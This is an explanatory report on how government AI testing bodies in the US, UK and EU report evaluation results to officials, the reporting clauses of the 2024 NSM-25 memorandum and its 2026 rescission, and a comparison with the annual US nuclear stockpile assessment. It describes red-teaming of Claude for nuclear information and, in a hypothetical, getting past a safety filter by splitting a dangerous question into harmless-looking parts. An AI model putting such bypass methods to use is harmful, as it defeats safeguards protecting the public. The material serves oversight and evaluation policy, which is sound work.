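# Reporting by government AI evaluation bodies to senior officials

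## Who tests advanced AI for governments, and who receives the results

Public bodies test advanced AI models for governments and report the results to ministers, presidents, legislatures and the companies that built the models. The United States and the United Kingdom each founded an institute to do this in late 2023, and the European Union gave a similar task to an office of the European Commission. Developers test their own models too, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Some tests also require secret information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it worked with the US Department of Energy instead of assessing nuclear risks alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive.

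Most of this work concerns frontier models. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the official 2024 US definition of a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. Because the cutting edge keeps advancing, a model can drop out of the category within a year or so of its release.

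### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a number of attempts at each, and a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. To measure how well a model can hack, for example, an evaluator might write 40 tasks, each of which is to break into a practice computer, and let the model try each one ten times. If the model breaks in on 60 of the 400 attempts, its success rate is 15 per cent.

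Very different models can have that rate. A model scores 15 per cent if it breaks into six of the machines every time and never into the other 34, but also if it has a 15 per cent chance on every machine. With the second model, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts will get into any given machine about four times in five (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). For an official to be able to use a finding, it therefore needs to include the version of the model, the test, the number of attempts and some measure of the uncertainty as well as the rate.

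The evaluator also has to choose whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Safeguards are measures the developer has added to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or filters that block a question or an answer. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, while a test with them measures what a user can get out of it. In the example, the success rate might fall from 15 per cent to 1 per cent with safeguards on. The lower figure is less likely to hold over time, because users keep finding ways round safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's files for download (an "open-weight" release), anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards.

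A low score can also mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, software tools, extra computing time or fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. In his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told the Department of Energy to test models both without significant modification and, where appropriate, with "fine-tuning or other modifications that could enhance performance". Without the second kind of test, officials cannot tell whether a model that failed could have succeeded with such changes.

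DualChem, a test that the data company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Scale also found that models usually answered questions they recognised as potentially dual-use, and that their refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. The accuracy figures measure capability and the pattern of refusals reflects safeguards, but neither directly measures what the researchers call uplift, the help a person gets beyond what they already know. A novice may be unable to turn a correct answer into a working synthesis.

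### From a result to a decision

An evaluator may tell an official what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or what should be done in response. Evaluators can test the first two, within limits. Test results can inform the response, but choosing one also requires judging how much risk is tolerable and what is worth giving up to reduce it.

A bad result usually leads to a mitigation, which is a change to the model, its safeguards or its release that is meant to lower the risk. The nuclear work with Anthropic is a fairly complete example. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, had been "red-teaming" the model Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year, trying to make it misbehave. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave the company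 a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

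The 5.2 per cent that the classifier missed are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a mitigation and that somebody has to accept or refuse. The company's figures also imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in real traffic. That difference matters for false alarms. Once the classifier was running, it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, and a second step, which reviews flagged conversations together, had to clear them. Testing the classifier is also narrower than a retest, in which the evaluator repeats the original red-teaming on the model with the classifier in place.

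The people who test AI models for governments seldom decide what to do about the results. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's AI testing centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the test apparently had little effect on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

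### The evaluators

The White House's 2024 memorandum divided American testing by subject and secrecy. The Department of Commerce was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields. Separately, any agency that wanted to use a model for national security work was to judge whether it was suitable.

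Commerce tests AI through a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The trade publication MeriTalk pointed out that the new name left out the word "safety". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page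 lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assessments of foreign systems.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has an AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The memorandum assigned it classified testing of how much a model could speed up cyber attacks. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page is mostly about protecting AI systems from theft and attack rather than measuring how well they can attack others. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has also given the agency's director the power to decide which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability.

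The NNSA, which mainly manages the American nuclear stockpile, is responsible for nuclear and radiological risk. The Department of Energy's *AI* page says the department coordinates government-wide assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

Britain does most of its testing at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The minister who renamed it told the UK Parliament that its staff worked on serious risks with security implications and did not decide what counted as bias. The institute's own website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its GOV.UK page places it in the Cabinet Office; the two pages may date from different times. It has no regulatory powers of its own, but it is much larger than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press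 story, puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one because it adds half of a two-year government loan to the American figure. Both comparisons put the British budget at between $80 million and $90 million.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also fine a developer, which neither the US centre nor UK AISI can do.

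### The recipients, and what they receive

A president or minister has the authority to act on a result but very little time to study it. A security adviser usually receives the evaluator's results first and decides which to pass on and in what form. In the American memorandum, this adviser was the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs, who was to pass both the Commerce and Energy reports to the president.

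Legislatures write the laws and approve funding, but they often learn about test results late or from newspapers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

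The developer is the only recipient that can change the model. Under the memorandum, if any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute at NIST was to be the main channel for telling the developer and passing on advice about mitigation. It also required agencies to share their test results with the institute within 30 days of finishing the tests, subject to the rules on classified information.

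What these readers need depends on timing as much as on rank. A pre-release warning concerns one model and has to arrive while the developer can still change the model or delay its release. The White House asked for something like this in 2024. It told the institute to seek early access to at least two frontier models and, before their release, to share the risks it found and suitable mitigations with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developers concerned.

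A periodic report, such as the annual one to the president that the same memorandum required, covers many models over a year or so. It comes too late to stop most of them, but it lets a reader see whether a weakness keeps coming back after each supposed fix, which no warning about a single model can show.

Public technical papers reach more readers, including researchers who can dispute the method, but the evaluator must leave out classified or commercially confidential material, and officials are not required to reply. The US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is one example.

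### Three questions for any report

Readers can ask the same three questions of all these documents: what the evaluator found, what anyone did about it, and how far the methods can be trusted. These questions correspond to the headings that the 2024 memorandum prescribed for the annual report. The Trump administration rescinded the requirement to produce that report in June 2026.

Most officials would ask about findings and fixes without prompting, but they are less likely to ask about methods and are badly placed to judge the answer. In the invented hacking test, treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points around the 15 per cent. If the model solved six of the 40 tasks every time and the rest never, there are effectively only 40 results, and the margin is about 11 points. A minister who reads "15 per cent" in a summary cannot tell which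 margin applies, and one who reads "the model could not complete the attack" cannot tell whether testers spent two days or two months on elicitation.

Secrecy makes this worse, and some of it is unavoidable. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that a trustworthy test has to use questions that are new to the models, so the evaluator must keep them from the public. Few people besides the evaluator can see classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch a mistake.

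An adequacy statement, in which evaluators say whether their methods could support their conclusions, is a partial remedy. It can disclose how much elicitation the testers did, whether they had a version of the model without safeguards, and which developers declined to take part, as they can where testing is voluntary. Because evaluators are judging their own work in these statements, the Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, to act as outside assessors. The Federation concedes that this would take extra time and resources, and would leave the final decision with cleared government agencies.

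## The annual report to the President ordered in 2024

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25 and issued on 24 October 2024, ordered the AI Safety Institute to report to the president at least once a year on assessments of frontier models. CSIS quotes a senior official who called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute. The institute was then about a year old and had no legislation of its own, so its duty to report rested on a presidential directive alone. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte was still promising to reintroduce a bill that would give it statutory authority, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*.

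Section 3.3(e)(v) requires the annual report. The first was due within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and had to reach the president through the national security adviser. The institute also had to give it to other agencies "as appropriate", but did not have to give it to Congress or the public. Three clauses, about 60 words in all, require the report to cover findings, mitigation and the adequacy of the methods, and leave most of the practical choices to the institute.

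Suppose that in March 2025 the institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter. When the institute repeats the test in April, the filter blocks nine in ten of its questions, and the developer releases the model. In May a tester gets past the filter by splitting one question into several harmless-looking ones, and the developer promises to deal with this in its next model.

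### Findings

Clause (A) requires a summary of findings from "AI safety assessments" of frontier models, whether the institute did them itself or received them from others. The memorandum's broad definition of AI safety covers harm from malicious use, accidents, failures and unintended behaviour, and extends to the systems built around a model and the ways people use them. The institute's voluntary tests also had to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The virus result would clearly belong in the report, and a finding that a model treats job applicants unfairly might too.

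Because the scope is so wide, the order and weight of the findings matter, but the clause has no rule for either and no scale of severity. The institute could have complied by opening its report with the virus result or by putting it in a table with forty minor ones. It also did not have to give the model's version, the number of attempts or the uncertainty.

A more serious gap is the lack of information about untested models. If a developer refuses access, there is no assessment to summarise, and the institute did not have to list the developers it had approached without success. Readers could therefore mistake good results for two models for good news about the whole industry, when the most worrying model might belong to a company that had declined to take part.

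### Mitigation

Clause (B) required the institute (AISI in the memorandum) to summarise "whether AISI deemed risk mitigation necessary to resolve any issues identified" and to give its conclusions about how well any mitigations had worked. This is probably the most useful of the three clauses, because an evaluator who only lists results can avoid saying whether any of them matters.

In the virus case, the institute would report that it had considered a mitigation necessary and that the developer had added a filter. Its conclusions on efficacy should include both the success in April and the workaround in May. But the clause does not expressly require a retest, so the institute could have drawn its conclusions from the developer's own figures, and the president would have learned much less.

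The word "necessary" has no definition either. One official might think a filter necessary if a model gives a novice any help with a virus, while another might think so only if the model can guide the novice through the whole process. The clause does not require the institute to state its threshold, name the person who made the judgement or give reasons for leaving a problem alone.

The clause also causes problems when a developer refuses to add a filter the institute has asked for. The report must still record that the institute considered mitigation necessary, but there is no mitigation whose effectiveness it can discuss, and it need not explain why there is none. The clause sets no deadline for a fix either, so the developer's promise to deal with the workaround in its next model could stay open indefinitely, and no official has to accept the residual risk in the meantime.

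Later reports could even omit a problem that is still unresolved. The clauses cover issues that assessments identify, but do not require a running list of unresolved ones. If nobody tested the virus model again after the first report, the institute could leave the model out of the second.

### The adequacy of the methods

Clause (C) requires a summary of the adequacy of the "science-based tools and methods" behind the assessments. The memorandum does not specify what the methods must be adequate for, and they may be adequate for one conclusion but not another. In the virus case, a few clear successes are enough to show that the model can help a novice. The April retest shows only that the filter blocked most of the questions the institute thought of asking. A single paragraph calling the methods "adequate" would satisfy the clause but hide this difference.

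The clause also applies only to methods that someone used. Read strictly, it would not require the institute to report that it had no good test for models that act on their own, though a president would surely want to know. Because the findings could include other agencies' work, the institute also had to judge methods that it had not chosen and, where the tests were classified, might not have been allowed to examine in full.

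The memorandum gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to issue guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities and on testing "the efficacy of safety and security mitigations". By the same date it had to develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and writing code. The institute could then have used its guidance as a standard and stated in July which assessments met it. This would have been optional, because clause (C) does not mention the guidance.

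### The Energy Department's parallel duty

The Department of Energy had to give the president a separate assessment on the same day. Section 3.3(f)(iii)(B) covers nuclear and radiological risk, which the memorandum excluded from the institute's remit. Its wording on methods matches that of the law on the annual assessment of American nuclear weapons, but the two duties differ in several ways.

| | AI Safety Institute | Department of Energy |
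|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Its own and those that others shared with it | Its own, from the preceding 12 months |
| Findings | A summary of findings from the assessments | A concise summary of the findings of each evaluation |
| Action | Whether the institute deemed mitigation necessary | A recommendation on whether corrective action is necessary |
| Earlier fixes | Conclusions on how well any mitigation worked | No requirement |
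| Methods | A summary of their adequacy | A concise statement of their adequacy |

The department had to account for every evaluation, so it could not report a bad result only as part of a general statement about the year. It also had to make a recommendation, which changed what both the evaluator and the president had to do.

When an institute summarises its own judgement, it describes a decision it has already made. The president can read that the institute considered a filter necessary, note that the matter seems to be in hand, and do nothing. A recommendation leaves the decision to its recipient. If the Energy Department wrote that a model needed corrective action, the president or his adviser would have to accept the advice, reject it or visibly ignore it. Anyone who later investigated an accident could compare the advice with the response.

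Making recommendations is also harder for the evaluator, because choosing between a better filter, a delay and no release means weighing drawbacks it did not measure. Political pressure may lead it to soften its advice. An agency that depends on companies for early access to models has another reason to be cautious, because a company harmed by one recommendation may not volunteer its next model.

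The institute could still recommend mitigations to developers, and was the government's channel for doing so. It makes sense for a measurement agency that cannot compel anyone to send its advice to the company that can change the model, but this fails when the company refuses to act on it. The president is one of the few people who could then apply more pressure, but the report to him did not have to include a recommendation.

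The department's duty has the opposite weakness, since it includes no follow-up. For example, Anthropic built a classifier from the nuclear agency's list of warning signs, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported in late August that the company was also developing a way to block worrying nuclear conversations while allowing legitimate engineering questions. An assessment in the form the memorandum prescribed could have recommended both measures, but the department would not have had to report a year later whether the blocking worked or how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed. The institute's clause on mitigation would have required conclusions on those points.

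The department's duty explicitly includes one kind of corrective action: steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of "restricted data", a legal category of secret nuclear information, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The NNSA was supposed to build test facilities that could use such data, so both the tests and the models could create a security problem. Here the department could base its recommendation on an existing law, whereas the institute could rely only on the companies' cooperation.

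### How results were to reach the president

The institute's main source was its own testing. By 22 April 2025 it had to "pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to cover weapons, cyber attacks, malicious behaviour without human direction, and a model's ability to automate the building of other models with such capabilities. The duty was "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute could have met it by asking, even if the companies had refused.

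NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had already announced agreements under which the institute would receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* linked the testing requirement to those agreements. Testing one model from each company would have met the minimum of two.

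The institute also had to warn the national security adviser before a tested model came out, so the adviser would hear about a serious problem twice, with new information in the annual report. In the hypothetical case, the adviser would learn about the virus result before the release and about the workaround in July.

Other agencies supplied the rest under the 30-day rule. The rule also covered tests that an agency funded but did not run, such as those carried out by a contractor or university. A test that ended after 21 June 2025 could miss the first report even if everyone followed the rule.

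Classified work was slower and narrower. The National Security Agency had until 21 February 2025 to develop rapid classified testing for cyber threats, and the NNSA had to "seek to develop" the equivalent for nuclear and radiological risks by the same date. The NNSA then had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model by 22 April and within 30 days of receiving the model at a suitable level of classification. If it used all 30 days, and then the 30 days allowed for sharing, the institute might wait two months and would then receive only what secrecy rules allowed.

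The Energy Department's assessment went to the president separately, also through the national security adviser. The reporting clauses did not require anyone to combine it with the institute's report. If a model had moderate weaknesses in both biology and nuclear matters, the adviser's staff would have had to notice the pattern themselves.

### No sign of a first report

Web searches turn up no sign that either the institute or the Energy Department delivered its first report. This is weak evidence that they failed to do so, because the memorandum did not require publication and the department's assessment would very likely have contained classified material. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three clauses led to any reports, or whether those reports were useful.

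A third kind of report makes the public record harder to interpret. Section 6 of the memorandum required Commerce, Energy and several other departments to report to the president on everything they had done under it, also within 270 days. Commerce could have reported that the institute had tested two models, without giving the results. Evidence that a department had reported on NSM-25 would therefore not prove that the president had received any findings.

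The change of president in January 2025 put the arrangement in doubt. After the election, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that Donald Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, although presidents have tended to preserve more of their predecessors' policy in national security than in other areas. Trump instead revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and ordered a review of the actions agencies had taken under it. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that this review would have to include the memorandum, because the revoked order had called for it. According to Brookings, the review had a limit of 180 days, which would have ended within days of the first reports' due date.

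The reporting requirement remained in force in the meantime. WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025), a law firm's analysis from April, listed the memorandum among the directives still in effect. Officials who had to prepare the reports could not know whether the new administration wanted them. The institute's name changed in June, seven weeks before the report was due.

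The evidence about the Energy Department's ability to do the testing is firmer. In December 2025 the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems, began a $28.4 million investment in the NNSA. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* page says that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The memorandum had set February 2025 as the target for rapid evaluation of this kind. A case for funding tends to stress what is missing, and this money also covers wildfire mapping and software for radiological emergencies. Even so, a candid statement in July 2025 on the adequacy of the department's methods would probably have had to mention the limited infrastructure.

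### Rescission in June 2026

Trump ended both duties on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". If the second reports were due a year after the first, they would have been due 46 days later.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. These reasons had little to do with testing for dangerous capabilities, and the fact sheet did not mention the evaluation reports. The reports may have been dropped simply because they were part of a document that the administration disliked for other reasons.

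NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026, a period of 120 days, to submit standardised methods for testing AI in national security. The methods go to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review before any publication. Standard methods could make it easier to judge whether a test was good enough, a judgement the earlier memorandum left to the institute. But the new requirement does not cover test results, and it mainly concerns whether systems the government itself uses are secure and reliable.

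Some reporting to the White House also continues, but it concerns contractors. Agency heads may grant waivers to keep contractors whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the new policies, and they must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The published text does not require a similar report for a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. A classified annex was due by 3 September 2026 and could contain such a requirement.

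The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticized NSPM-11 on other grounds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that agencies received little guidance on how to respect constitutional rights and privacy when they use AI.

Trump's executive order of the same month on AI and cybersecurity did not restore the institute's reporting line to the president either. It gave the renamed centre no role, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Two members of the House introduced a bill on 29 July that would write the nuclear part of the testing into law. The bill directs the Energy Department to establish a national programme for evaluating the most advanced AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces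 the ATOMIC Act* (2026). If it passed, a president could not rescind it by memorandum, the way Trump rescinded NSM-25.

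## The nuclear weapons assessment that uses the same wording

The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* already requires the heads of the Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) to assess the condition of every type of weapon in the U.S. nuclear stockpile each year and report the results. Congress passed this requirement in 2002 and moved it from section 2525 of Title 50 to section 6117 of Title 10 in 2025.

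Several phrases in the law reappear in the White House's 2024 memorandum on AI.

| | U.S. Code on nuclear weapons | White House memorandum on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | "a concise statement regarding the adequacy of the science-based tools and methods" | The same 12 words for the Energy Department; "a summary of the adequacy" of such methods for the AI Safety Institute |
| Unresolved problems | Whether underground nuclear tests are "necessary to resolve any issues identified in the assessments" | Whether the institute deemed mitigation "necessary to resolve any issues identified in the assessments"; almost the same words for the department |
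| Findings | "a concise summary of the findings and recommendations" of expert teams | "a concise summary of the findings" of each evaluation by the department |

The drafters probably borrowed the wording from the law, though the memorandum's reporting clauses do not cite it. "Science-based" is a strange description of an AI test, but in the weapons programme it refers to the simulations, laboratory experiments and old records that replaced full nuclear explosions. The memorandum also directed the NNSA, which runs that programme, to test AI models for nuclear risk.

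### An annual report in place of explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 1995 President Clinton announced his support for a treaty banning all such explosions and ordered an annual report on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable without testing. He said that if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense could no longer certify a high level of confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the halt to testing and the annual reports continued.

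*Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the annual report on the weapons differs from a new certification. A laboratory certifies a warhead type once, by showing that it meets military requirements such as explosive yield and the conditions it must survive. Each year, the laboratories assess whether the type still meets those requirements.

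### The yearly cycle

One assessment cycle takes about 14 months, and more than 1,000 people at Los Alamos alone contribute to it. Much of the evidence comes from continuous surveillance, in which staff pick weapons from the stockpile at random, take them apart, inspect them and test them in the laboratory or in flight. If they find a defect that might matter, they open a "significant finding investigation" to establish its cause, extent and effects.

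The laboratories then write a technical report on each weapon type. As Shalles explains in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (2020), nobody at Los Alamos does new calculations or experiments for these reports. Staff summarise existing work and circulate three main drafts between March and July, and the other laboratories, the NNSA and military officers comment on them.

Los Alamos and Livermore assess the nuclear explosive itself by comparing margins with uncertainties. They list the factors the explosion depends on, then estimate how far each is from the point of failure (the margin) and how wrong that figure could be (the uncertainty). Suppose some quantity must reach 100 units for the weapon to work, and simulations give a value of 130, plus or minus 10. The margin of 30 is three times the uncertainty. If the simulations were accurate only to within 25 units, the ratio would fall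 to 1.2, and the laboratory would have much less reason for confidence even though its best estimate was still 130.

Each director must also set up a red team, which challenges the assessment rather than attacking a model as in AI testing. The team must include experts from both of the other laboratories, and it reports to the director whose laboratory it is reviewing. GAO found that members could interview staff without telling management first, and that some were retired employees, which people at the laboratories saw as a source of independence. But the teams had no budget of their own and could only ask questions and make recommendations, not run experiments or gather data.

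The law allows but does not require the NNSA to create "dual validation teams", whose members come from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the weapon. The teams have access to all data from surveillance and past explosions, and do their own calculations and experiments. The NNSA and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore started the practice in 2008, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Congress authorised it afterwards.

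Four Livermore teams use Livermore's computer models to assess the weapons that Los Alamos looks after. In the calendar Shalles describes, they brief the Los Alamos director in August but deliver their written reports in December, after the director has signed the annual letter. Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, has no equivalent rival in the United States, though it can test many more of its own products directly.

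The directors' reports, usually called letters, are due by 1 December. Sandia Lab News' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (2023) reported that Sandia's director signed that year's letter in September. A director must give the results for each weapon and say whether the scientific methods are adequate and whether the manufacturing plants have the tools to find and fix problems. The director must also summarise the conclusions of the red team and any validation team, and the significant finding investigations that began or were active in the previous year. The commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the use of strategic nuclear forces, reports separately and must discuss what other weapons or measures could replace any deficient weapon type.

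The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense departments, collects the reports, writes an executive summary and prepares a joint letter for the two Secretaries to sign. The Secretaries must send everything to the president by 1 February, and the president must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March. All the submissions are classified.

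### Problems that only an explosion could settle

Each reporting official must say whether any underground test is necessary to resolve a problem found in the assessments. If so, the official must identify the test and explain why nothing else would work. The official must also name any tests that would be valuable but not necessary, give the expected benefit of each, and say whether the country is ready to carry them out.

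Laboratory officials told GAO that before turning to a nuclear test, they would consider replacing a component, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some of the stockpile or accepting an exception to a military requirement. They also said that they would not wait for the annual report to raise an urgent problem, and that the Secretaries, the president and Congress would hear about it at once through other channels. Preparing a test could take 18 months or more, so the decision to conduct one would probably appear in an annual report before the test took place.

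The AI memorandum applies the phrase "necessary to resolve any issues" to mitigations or corrective actions, whereas the weapons law applies it to tests, which would produce more evidence. Evaluators therefore had to say whether a model needed fixing, but not which missing experiment would settle an open question.

Suppose the AI Safety Institute found that a model answered chemistry questions well, but the institute could not tell whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Rules modelled on the weapons law would have required the institute to tell the president whether a supervised laboratory trial was necessary to settle the question, why cheaper tests would not do, and whether the government was ready to run the trial.

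### Why the reports travel unaltered

The Secretaries must pass on each report from a director or the commander "without change", but they can add their own comments and conclusions. Neither the law nor GAO gives a reason for this rule.

The history suggests a reason for requiring the Secretaries to send the president the director's original assessment. A director who said that a weapon needed an explosive test would be giving the president very unwelcome news, and the Secretaries, who work for the president, might be tempted to soften it. With the original, the president can compare the director's judgement with the Secretaries' comments, and so can Congress, which receives the same documents.

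The rule also keeps disagreements between the experts visible. In the package for 2005, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether the scientific methods were adequate, and the laboratory directors disagreed with the commander about the long-term need for nuclear tests. The council highlighted both disputes in its executive summary. If the officials had needed to agree on a single text, they might have chosen wording that hid the disputes.

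Unaltered transmission does not protect the earlier stages, however. The red team's full report stays at the laboratory, so the president and Congress see only a summary of its criticisms, written by the director of the laboratory being criticized. The NNSA comments on drafts of the technical reports and tells the laboratories not to use those reports to campaign for new facilities or upgrades, although it lets the directors choose the format of their letters.

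The AI memorandum had no comparable rule. It did not say whether the national security adviser, who was to pass on both reports, could edit or summarise them first.

### What the auditors found

Auditors first examined the process after the 2003 cycle, the first under the law. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Security Laboratories' Annual Reporting of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Assessment* (2004), all three laboratories met the deadline, and the auditors saw nothing that undermined the letters' validity. But the directors had not answered all the questions. Livermore's letter discussed progress on future methods, including the National Ignition Facility, a large experimental facility, but did not directly state whether its current methods were adequate. Los Alamos and Sandia left out the required summary of red-team findings. Only Sandia gave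 the required statement on manufacturing tools, because the other two considered the subject outside their remit.

Livermore had also forbidden its red team to do original calculations or experiments. The NNSA made Livermore lift the ban the following year, but based on GAO's later description of the team's resources, it still would not have had enough to run experiments.

The inspector general's auditors wanted the NNSA official who coordinated the assessment to read the red teams' reports and check that the laboratories had dealt with the criticisms. The NNSA refused, saying this might affect the independence of the process. Its objection looks weak, because the auditors had interviewed red-team members and concluded that such a review should not interfere with the teams' independence.

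The inspector general did not examine whether the scientific methods were appropriate. GAO audited the method of comparing margins with uncertainties in 2006 and concluded that the NNSA needed to refine it and manage it better. A year later, laboratory officials told GAO that the directors judged adequacy by whether the laboratories could continue to assess the stockpile effectively and efficiently, not by whether they could answer every question that might arise.

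This is a loose standard, and the officials acknowledged that the directors did not always reach the same conclusion. Livermore relied heavily on margins and uncertainties to judge its computer models, although the margins depended largely on simulation. The laboratories check their models against data from past explosions, so the reasoning is not entirely circular.

The record is weakest on fixes. In 2002 the inspector general found that the NNSA could account for the 26 most serious recommendations from significant finding investigations, but was not tracking another 74. The NNSA promised a database by December 2003. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Resolution of Significant Finding Investigation Recommendations* (2008) followed up by checking a sample of 130 corrective actions from 52 investigations. The laboratories had not carried out six of them, and nobody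 could establish the status of two more.

Eight out of 130 is a small share, and the auditors chose the sample by judgement, so the rate may not hold for the whole stockpile. It was more troubling that officials said the neglected actions had a low priority but had no documents to show that anyone had made that decision. The NNSA deployed the database in September 2008, almost five years late.

Congress later required the directors to summarise significant finding investigations in their letters. The law covers investigations that were active during the previous year but does not expressly cover unfinished repairs from closed investigations. A problem can therefore disappear from the annual report before anyone fixes it, much as it could have under the AI memorandum.

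Later reviewers were more positive about the experts' checks on one another. Peercy and Dahlburg (2016), in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, told a House subcommittee that peer review at the laboratories was "healthy and robust". The National Academies study they had led found that each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. Two teams can agree and both be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption, and the study reported a concern that independence might suffer as Los Alamos and Livermore exchanged staff and shared computer codes and ways of working.

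### How far the comparison holds

Los Alamos and Livermore mostly assess weapons they designed themselves, like an AI developer testing its own model, which makes outside reviewers more important. A government AI evaluator does not have this conflict of interest over the model, but it has one over its own tests, and the memorandum did not require anyone outside to challenge them.

Cross-laboratory review would be fairly easy to adapt. Staff from another agency or an allied institute could question a draft report, and a second team could test the same model with its own tasks, prompts and software. Agreement between the teams would be weaker evidence if they used the same benchmark.

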